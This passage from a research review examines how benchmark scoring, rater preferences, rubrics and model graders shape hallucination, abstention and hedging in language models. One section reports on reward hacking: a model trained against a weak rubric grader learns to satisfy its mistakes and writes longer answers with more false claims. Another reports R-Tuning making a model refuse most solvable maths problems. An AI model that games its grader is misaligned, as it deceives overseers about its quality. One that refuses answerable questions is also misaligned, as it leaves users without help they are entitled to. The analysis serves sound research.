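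The paper proposes stating the penalty in the question. The question would instruct the model to answer only if its confidence is above some target *t*, because an error loses *t*/(1 − *t*) points. This reverses the break-even rule by calculating the penalty from the target confidence. (For a target of 75%, the paper gives a penalty of 2, but its formula gives 3.) Some exams, such as earlier versions of the American SAT, have likewise stated the penalty for a wrong answer.

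Stating the target matters because a model can't adjust its caution to a penalty it isn't given, and if the penalty is hidden, which model scores best will depend on its size. Kalai and colleagues want these targets in the main benchmarks, since a separate hallucination test has little influence if all the prominent benchmarks reward guessing.

### Objections

*Incentives or Ontology?* (2025) rejects the starting point. It argues that a language model never chooses between answering and abstaining but only computes the next token, so incentives can change the style of its output but can't stop it from producing something. This is true of the mechanism, but "I don't know" is also a series of tokens, and training can make it more likely where the model would otherwise be wrong, as it does in the experiments below. The objection is stronger as a warning that no reward will remove every error,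 because a model can't always detect which of its answers are wrong.

A second difficulty is that the argument shows what a model should do to maximize its score, but not how much of today's hallucination comes from test scores. OpenAI accepts that evaluations don't directly cause hallucinations. Evaluations matter to the extent that developers use the results to choose training methods and models. Access to search doesn't remove the incentive to guess, because guessing still scores better on average than saying "I don't know" whenever the search finds nothing useful.

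The framework is also a poor fit for long answers. Kalai and colleagues count a response as an error if it contains at least one falsehood, the "any" rule again, though they acknowledge that a biography with one wrong date is better than one with ten. Their three categories don't distinguish minor errors from serious ones. Ideally, they would base the penalty on the harm a mistake would do in real use, but that harm varies too much between applications and users, so they settle for explicit, somewhat arbitrary targets.

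### Raters can reward guessing too

*On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) extends the argument from benchmarks to reward models. If a reward model scores long, confident answers higher than accurate ones, training a language model to maximize that score produces detailed but made-up answers.

Comparisons can have this effect even when raters care about accuracy. Suppose a rater compares an answer with "I don't know" and prefers the answer unless they notice an error in it. If the answer is right with probability *p* and the rater catches a fraction *c* of errors, the chance that the answer wins is:

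1 − *c*(1 − *p*)

A perfect rater (*c* = 1) prefers the answer as often as it is right, so answering is the better choice above 50% confidence, the same threshold as with a penalty of 1. A rater who catches 35% of errors, the better of the two rates in the WikiHowQA experiment, prefers the answer 65% of the time even if it is always wrong, so training a model on such choices never favors abstaining. Abstaining becomes the better choice for some questions only if raters catch more than half of all errors.

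Real raters may be warier of answers they can't check, or may like admissions of ignorance more, than this assumes. But raters penalised refusals heavily in the study by Hosking and colleagues, so a developer who wants a model to abstain sensibly probably can't rely on ordinary comparisons to train it.

### Training with three outcomes

Researchers have since built abstention into the reward. Wei, Yang and colleagues (*TruthRL*, 2025) trained small open models on factual questions with a reward of +1 for a correct answer, 0 for abstaining and −1 for an error. They compared this with a reward that gives −1 for both abstentions and errors.

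The training algorithm generates several responses to the same question and makes those with above-average rewards more likely. If two responses are right, five are wrong and three are "I don't know", the average reward is −0.3. The abstentions get 0, which is above average, so the model becomes more likely to abstain on that question. If five are right and two are wrong, the average is +0.3 and abstaining becomes less likely. The model therefore learns to decline questions it gets wrong more often than right, without having to state its confidence.

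The team also tried rewards of −0.5 and +0.5 for abstaining. If an abstention earns *a* points, the break-even confidence becomes (*k* + *a*) / (1 + *k*), and here *k* is 1. The table shows the results for Llama-3.1-8B on CRAG, a set of factual questions, with retrieved documents to read:

| Reward for abstaining | Break-even confidence | Correct | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | – | 48.8% | 43.5% | 7.7% |
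| −1 (two-way) | 0% | 60.3% | 39.5% | 0.2% |
| −0.5 | 25% | 57.7% | 26.9% | 15.4% |
| 0 (TruthRL) | 50% | 56.6% | 19.4% | 24.0% |
| +0.5 | 75% | 50.5% | 15.8% | 33.7% |

The two-way reward gave the most correct answers and almost eliminated abstention, as expected from Kalai and colleagues' argument. The neutral reward gave half as many errors but 3.7 percentage points fewer correct answers. The two-way model would therefore have correctly answered roughly 15% of the questions on which TruthRL abstained. Averaged over four question sets, the neutral reward's drop in correct answers was larger, at 7.8 points, while errors fell by 28.9 points.

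Raising the abstention reward from neutral to +0.5 was a much worse trade, since it removed 6.1 points of correct answers to avoid 3.6 points of errors. Wei and colleagues conclude that the neutral reward is best, but they measure success as correct answers minus errors, which counts an abstention as zero, as the neutral reward does. If an abstention were worth half as much to users as a correct answer, the model trained with +0.5 would score slightly higher, at 51.6 against 49.2.

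TruthRL also abstained when it should. On a set of hard questions that almost no method could answer, it declined 84.5% of the time and was wrong on the rest, while the two-way model was wrong nearly every time. This is the best available evidence that incentives change more than a model's style.

Abstention training can make a model decline questions it could previously answer, as happened with an older method called R-Tuning. As Wei and colleagues implemented it, R-Tuning draws 256 answers to each training question, labels the question "I don't know" if all of them are wrong, and trains the model on these labels. On GSM8K, which contains school maths problems unlike the training questions, the original model solved 83.0%. After R-Tuning, it abstained on 91.3% and solved 2.4%. Its error rate was low, at 6.4%, so a developer who tracked only errors would have considered the training a success.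 TruthRL abstained on 2.7% of the problems and solved 84.6%.

*Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) also makes the reward for "I don't know" adjustable. It reports that moderate rewards cut wrong answers considerably without a severe loss of performance, especially in larger models.

These methods need questions with a known correct answer, so that a grader can sort responses into correct, incorrect and "I don't know". This three-way reward has no category for a partly correct answer, such as an explanation of tides that is right about one bulge and wrong about the other.

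### Hedged and partial answers

Most good answers to hard questions fall between a confident claim and "I don't know". Kalai and colleagues list hedging, leaving out details and asking a question as other ways to signal uncertainty. Asking makes sense when the original question is ambiguous, such as when someone asks about phones and might mean mobiles or landlines.

A model can stay useful without guessing by leaving out details it is unsure of. Suppose it is 95% sure that someone's birthday is in autumn but only 20% sure that it is 30 September. A right-or-wrong grader that expects a date gives no credit for "sometime in autumn", so the model scores better by naming the day. Kalai and colleagues propose instead that a model should give the most useful response for which its confidence reaches a set target. With a target of 75%, the model would answer "sometime in autumn".

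Hedging keeps the detail and adds a warning, and the reward has to give the warning a price. Suppose a plain answer earns 1 point if it is right and loses 3 if it is wrong, while a hedged answer earns 0.6 or loses 1. These values are invented, but they produce a sensible policy:

- below 62.5% confidence, abstain
- between 62.5% and about 83%, answer with a hedge
- above 83%, answer plainly

If a correct hedged answer earned the full point, hedging would score higher on average than a plain answer at every confidence below 100%, and the model would learn to hedge everything. InstructGPT's reply about the cannonball and the pumpkin looks like a mild case of this. A warning attached to every claim doesn't help readers decide which claims to check.

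Expressing confidence as a number is more precise than using a word such as "probably", but it can sound absurd. Kalai and colleagues give the example of a model's answer that it is "1/365 certain" of a birthday. Ordinary phrases are easier to read, but raters may disagree about how much certainty they express.

Rating instructions rarely include credit for stating what a partial answer leaves out. If answer C, which misses the second tide, ended with "I don't know why there are two", it would probably tie with the original on every criterion in WebGPT's list, because the admission is neither unsupported information nor an answer to the core question. Yet the admission makes the answer better, since it shows readers who might have missed the gap what to look up next. Raters also tend to favour confident answers, so developers who want such admissions would have to ask for them explicitly.

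## Replacing raters with rubrics and model graders

Comparing answers for WebGPT took raters about 3,600 hours. A language model can apply similar written criteria in a small fraction of that time, and developers can rerun the grading whenever they change the criteria. Some teams give the model general criteria, such as truthfulness, for every answer, while others give it a separate rubric for each question. Either way, someone other than the rater now has to decide which qualities count and by how much.

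### One grader, four scores

To build a large set of comparisons without human raters, Cui, Yuan and colleagues (2023), in *UltraFeedback*, collected 63,967 prompts, including the questions in TruthfulQA. For each prompt, they picked four models at random from a pool of 17 and had each write an answer. GPT-4 then marked every answer from 1 to 5 on four criteria:

- instruction following: whether it does what the user asked, within any restrictions
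- truthfulness: whether it fits the prompt and real-world knowledge, without contradicting itself
- honesty: whether it expresses uncertainty when it should
- helpfulness: whether it gives useful and correct information

The honesty criterion rewards admitting uncertainty, which WebGPT's list didn't cover. GPT-4 received a written description of the marks for each criterion. It was shown all four answers at once so that it would apply the same standard to each, and it had to give a reason for every mark.

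One user asked for the general consensus on the best time to take vitamin D supplements. For instruction following, GPT-4 gave 3 to a short answer that recommended the morning or afternoon, because the answer lacked detail. It gave 5 to the longest answer, a list of four tips. One of these, to take the supplement after spending time in the sun, is doubtful advice, but the truthfulness mark covers that, so the answer's final score depends on how the four marks are combined.

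Cui and colleagues averaged the scores, so a point for truthfulness counts as much as a point for instruction following. An answer with 2 for truthfulness and 5 for everything else gets 4.25 and beats an answer with 4 for everything.

The team trained a reward model on these averages, together with several sets of human preferences. The model predicted WebGPT raters' choices 65.2% of the time. When the team replaced the four marks with one overall score from GPT-4, accuracy fell to 62.0%. Separate questions may help a model grader as they help people, although GPT-4 also received the answers one at a time when it gave overall scores.

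On 400 pairs of answers, GPT-4 agreed with each of three students 59.7% of the time on average, counting ties as a third option. The students agreed with one another about as often, between 55% and 58% of the time. This doesn't mean GPT-4 was as accurate as the students. Its verdicts differed from theirs on maths, coding and logic problems, and when an expert worked out the correct answers, they were closer to the students' verdicts.

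### Points for and against

HealthBench, which Arora and colleagues at OpenAI released in 2025, replaces general criteria with a rubric for each question. It has 5,000 conversations about health and about 48,000 criteria that physicians wrote for them, or roughly ten per conversation. Shi, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Safety-Preserving Medical LLM Fine-Tuning via Bilevel Data Selection*, use it to test medical chatbots. Each criterion is worth between −10 and +10 points, and a model grader decides whether the answer meets it, yes or no. Meeting a criterion with negative points means making the mistake that it describes. The score for one answer is:

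score = points for all the criteria it meets / total of the positive points

One answer can score below zero. The overall result is the average over all conversations, cut off at 0 and 1.

A rubric of this sort for answers A, B and C to the question about tides might look as follows.

| Criterion | Points | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explains why the sea bulges on both sides | +8 | yes | yes | no |
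| Says that tides are larger around the new and full Moon | +2 | yes | no | yes |
| Gives the time between high tides | +2 | yes | no | no |
| Makes a claim with nothing to back it up | −5 | yes | no | no |
| Score | | 7/12 = 58% | 8/12 = 67% | 2/12 = 17% |

The points make the priorities explicit, so anyone can see, and object to, the fact that an unsupported claim loses more points than two extra facts earn but fewer than the explanation earns. With a penalty of −3, A would come first with 75%. Even the largest penalty on the scale, −10, would only bring A level with C. WebGPT's list, taken literally, puts C above A. To get that result, this rubric would have to give the explanation fewer points.

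WebGPT's researchers ranked the criteria by importance once for all questions, and raters applied that ranking loosely. In HealthBench, physicians decide how much each criterion matters separately for each conversation, so a mistake about a dose can lower the score far more than a mistake about a drug's history. Anything not covered by any criterion has no effect on the score.

### From rubric scores to rewards

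Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, used rubrics to train models as well as to test them. Physicians are too expensive to write rubrics for tens of thousands of training questions, so the team had GPT-4o or o3-mini write them from a reference answer to each question. The model labelled every criterion as essential, important, optional or a pitfall, and the researchers chose a weight for each label: 1.0, 0.7, 0.3 and 0.9. They phrased pitfalls positively, such as "avoids misinformation", so that an answer earns the weight by avoiding the mistake. If *c* is 1 for a criterion that the answer meets and 0 otherwise, and *w* is its weight, the reward is:

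reward = sum of *w* × *c* / sum of *w*

As in TruthRL, training favours answers with above-average rewards, here out of 16 that the model writes to each question.

One of the medical questions asks how much sodium bicarbonate to give a patient with severe acidosis in the first four hours. According to the reference answer, the usual formula gives 780 milliequivalents, but correcting the acidity too fast is dangerous, so the patient should get about 150. The rubric has two essential criteria (using the formula and recommending 150), three important ones, one optional one and one pitfall, for a total weight of 5.3. The pitfall is giving only the full calculated dose without mentioning the risks of correcting too fast. Suppose an answer applies the formula, uses the patient's data correctly, and then recommends all 780 milliequivalents with no warning. It earns 1.0 for the formula and 0.7 for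 the data, or 32% of the maximum. "I don't know" earns only 0.9, for avoiding the pitfall, or 17%. Training a model on this rubric would therefore favor a fivefold overdose over "I don't know", unless the model also found better answers. A HealthBench-style criterion worth −10 for recommending the full dose would reverse the ranking of these two answers.

A rubric also carries over errors from its question. One science question asks how "immulcifiers" affect solubility. The word doesn't exist and is presumably a misspelling of "emulsifiers". The rubric repeats it and gives points for explaining what immulcifiers do, but none for pointing out the mistake.

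The team also tried giving the grader the whole rubric and asking for a single mark from 1 to 10. This worked better overall than adding up weights, but it hides the priority order again, because the grader decides how much each criterion matters. The table shows results with this method for a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, which the team trained on HealthBench questions and tested on 1,000 others:

| What the grader had besides the question and answer | HealthBench score |
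|---|---|
| Nothing | 23.9% |
| A reference answer | 31.7% |
| A rubric that a model wrote without the reference answer | 32.0% |
| The physicians' rubric | 34.8% |
| A rubric that a model wrote from the reference answer | 35.9% |

Models can apparently write useful rubrics if they have a good answer to work from. In a separate comparison, removing the importance labels raised the score slightly, from 37.2% to 38.8%, and removing the pitfalls made no difference. Gunjal and colleagues suggest that models are poor at predicting which mistakes an answer will contain, so the pitfalls they write rarely match the mistakes in actual answers.

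Researchers have since extended the method. According to a survey, *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), some teams combine rubrics with automatic checks for questions that have a known answer, and one method, QuRL, builds a rubric for each question from web pages. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, use a reward that allows for negative points but always stays between 0 and 1. Write *T* for the points an answer earns under HealthBench's rules, *P* for the total of the positive points and *N* for the total of the negative points without the minus sign. HealthBench's score is then *T*/*P*, and this reward is:

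reward = (*T* + *N*) / (*P* + *N*)

In the tides example, A gets 12/17, B gets 13/17, and "I don't know" gets 5/17 for avoiding the one fault on the list. The credit for saying nothing does not change how answers rank in training, because training compares only answers to the same question, and both formulas rank those identically.

### People and GPT-4o judge the same citations

Checking whether a passage supports a sentence is a narrower task than grading a whole answer. In the TREC evaluation of 2024, both people and GPT-4o did it for answers from 45 systems on 36 topics, choosing between full, partial and no support. For 22 topics, the human judges worked from scratch. For the other 14, they saw GPT-4o's verdict and could change it. Thakur and colleagues report how often the two agreed:

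| | From scratch | Editing GPT-4o's verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Sentences judged | 6,742 | 4,165 |
| Same verdict | 56% | 72% |
| GPT-4o saw more support | 31% | 20% |
| The human judge saw more support | 13% | 8% |

For verdicts made from scratch, GPT-4o and the human judges would have agreed about 34% of the time by chance, given how often each chose each verdict. GPT-4o was also more generous. With half credit for partial support, its verdicts give the sentences a score of 64%, compared with 53% from the human judges.

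Judges may have accepted what GPT-4o suggested, so the higher agreement in the second column doesn't show that editing produced better verdicts. To find out who was right, the team had another person judge 537 of the disagreements afresh. This person agreed with GPT-4o in just over half of them, and with the original judge in 31% of cases where that judge had worked from scratch and 37% where the judge had seen GPT-4o's verdict and overruled it. If this person's judgments are reliable, people who overruled GPT-4o were wrong more often than right.

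That is far from certain, because it rests on one person, who marked half of the disputed sentences as fully supported and may have been lenient. The original judges had marked 47% of them as having no support. A second model, Llama 3.1, mostly agreed with GPT-4o, but both models chose partial support for about half of the sentences, so their agreement may reflect a shared tendency to choose that label rather than better judgment. GPT-4o also confused police with security specialists, overlooked the ends of sentences, and chose partial support when a passage merely covered a similar theme.

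These mistakes matter less for ranking systems than for judging individual answers. The rank correlations that Thakur and colleagues report imply that GPT-4o and people working from scratch put roughly 94% of pairs of systems in the same order. The equivalent figure for individual answers is only about 75%. GPT-4o is therefore much safer for an organiser who wants to know which system cites best than for a developer who needs a reward for each answer.

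### Biases and missing knowledge

Cui and colleagues warn that model graders can favour answers because of their length, style or position in a pair. Position bias is the easiest to detect, since a fair grader should give the same verdict when the two answers are swapped. A grader that gives one verdict per pair also doesn't show whether raters would be unanimous or evenly split.

*Judging with Confidence* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2025) tried to fix both problems by training two small graders to estimate the probability that raters would prefer one answer. Training improved consistency by 7% to 81% when the answers were swapped. However, the better grader's estimates were still typically off by about 28 percentage points, and rescaling an untrained grader's probabilities did nearly as well. The raters were also mostly Gemini 2.5 Flash playing different characters, so the graders learned to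 predict mostly simulated disagreement. But on a separate set with human labels, the better grader agreed with people 73% of the time, more often than GPT-4 did.

Without search, a model grader has to judge facts from memory unless somebody supplies them. A rubric supplies the facts it lists. The bicarbonate rubric contains the figure of 150, so the grader can check for it without medical knowledge. But if an answer adds a false claim about another drug, the rubric doesn't help, and the grader has to rely on memory, like a rater without sources.

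### Learning to satisfy the grader

A grader's occasional mistakes become more serious in training, because the model being trained can learn to trigger them. Mahmoud and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on medical and science questions, using GPT-4o-mini as the grader in some runs and the more accurate GPT-OSS-120B in others. They then had GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 apply the same rubrics to the same answers. At regular intervals, they measured the point-weighted share of criteria newly credited by the training grader that all three reference models rejected.

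| Training grader | Medical questions | Science questions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | rose from 39% to 65% | rose from 63% to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | stayed between 15% and 21% | stayed between 19% and 28% |

With the weak grader, the reward kept rising, but scores from the reference models rose much less. The medical model's HealthBench score peaked partway through training and then lost a quarter of its gain. With the stronger grader, the score was still rising at the end of training.

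The team sorted 53,447 wrongly credited criteria into three groups of similar size. In the first, a grader credited an answer that met only part of a criterion, such as explaining one tidal bulge when the rubric asked for both. In the second, it credited points that the answer only implied, and in the third, it accepted related ideas in place of the right one. Both graders made these mistakes in nearly the same proportions, but GPT-4o-mini made about seven times as many as the other grader.

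This makes some of Gunjal and colleagues' results harder to interpret. They used GPT-4o-mini both to grade answers during training and to score their main HealthBench comparison, so part of the improvement may come from answers that fit that model's grading in particular. Their models also improved, though by much less, on GPQA-Diamond, a set of multiple-choice science questions where the score hardly depends on the grader.

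### Errors that no criterion covers

A better grader can't correct a rubric that leaves something out. In the medical run with the stronger grader, Mahmoud and colleagues had the three reference models judge the trained model's answers against the original model's. The judges chose the trained model's answers on 85.8% of the questions when they used the rubric, but chose the original model's on 78.4% when they didn't.

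Without the rubric, the judges marked each answer from 1 to 7 on several qualities, and training changed the average marks as follows:

| Quality | Change after training |
|---|---|
| Completeness | +1.07 |
| Factual correctness | −0.85 |
| Overall quality | −1.02 |
| Relevance | −1.10 |
| Conciseness | −2.91 |

The trained model wrote much longer answers with more claims, and more of the claims were false. The rubrics help explain why. Criteria that reward an answer for containing something carried 90.2% of the weight, while criteria that check for errors or unwanted content carried only 8.6%. The formula allows negative points, but every weight in the training data was positive. HealthBench is more balanced, at 76.1% and 22.5%, but it also gives most of its weight to what an answer includes. A rubric writer can list the facts that a good explanation of tides should contain, but not every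 false or irrelevant claim an answer might make.

The evidence is correlational, and the team didn't test whether adding negative criteria would have prevented the decline. The judges were also models, though they agreed with human experts on individual criteria about as well as experts agree with each other. If the judges shared the usual bias towards long answers, it would have favoured the trained model, so their preference for the shorter answers is fairly convincing.

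### Possible remedies

A grader with a search engine can check statements that no rubric mentions, which addresses the false claims directly. Jafari and colleagues' measure of factual precision works much like this, but its searches left most claims unsettled, so a developer would still have to decide how to treat them. Penalising every unsettled claim would discourage padding, but it would also discourage many true statements.

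Rubrics written for individual questions work better than one general list. Gunjal and colleagues found that models trained with a fixed set of criteria, such as "response is concise", performed worse because the criteria missed what each question required. But a model can still exploit question-specific rubrics, as Mahmoud and colleagues' model did. Rubrics may also have to change during training. Mahmoud and colleagues suggest adding criteria for faults the model has started to produce, reweighting criteria, and using more negative ones. Adding criteria as faults appear seems more promising than asking a model to guess the pitfalls in advance, which made no difference in Gunjal and colleagues' test.

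Developers can also stop training before the model goes too far. Mahmoud and colleagues propose a test that needs no outside judge. The model writes answers with the rubric, and the team measures how much less likely it would be to write them without it. This difference shrinks while the model is learning to follow the rubric. In all four main runs, it was smallest within 100 training steps of when the reference models' rewards peaked. The test can show that the model has stopped learning from a weak grader, but not that the rubric is incomplete.

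People can check a model grader's verdicts without relying on the rubric's coverage or another model's judgment. Shi and colleagues had clinicians review a sample of a model grader's verdicts on whether medical answers were safe for patients. The clinicians and the grader agreed 88.8% of the time, with a chance-corrected agreement of 0.73. That is good agreement for most purposes, but they still disagreed on about one answer in nine.

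### What human raters still do

Human annotation is expensive, especially when it takes expertise, so people rarely compare thousands of pairs of answers in this work. *ActiveUltraFeedback* (Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues, 2026) lists the open models Zephyr, Tulu 3 and Olmo 2 among those trained on preferences from model judges. The team also uses a model judge, which lets them run large experiments that others can repeat, but they say they don't aim to replace human preferences completely. Their method looks for pairs in which one answer is probably much better, and it matches or beats earlier methods with as little as a sixth of the judgments. Needing fewer judgments would help even more with human raters, though the team didn't test that.

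Some developers use no judge. According to Melikidze and colleagues, the training pairs for Olmo 3 came from a large and a small model of the same family. The developers assumed that the large model writes the better answer, and nobody checked whether its claims were supported.

People now spend more of their time on the material that graders and models learn from. Physicians wrote HealthBench's criteria, and Shi and colleagues had clinicians review 25,000 medical answers, which GPT-5.6 Sol had rewritten to be safer, before training on them. People also test the graders, as Shi and colleagues' clinicians and the independent judge for TREC did. These are research projects, so they provide little evidence of how many human comparisons commercial developers still buy.
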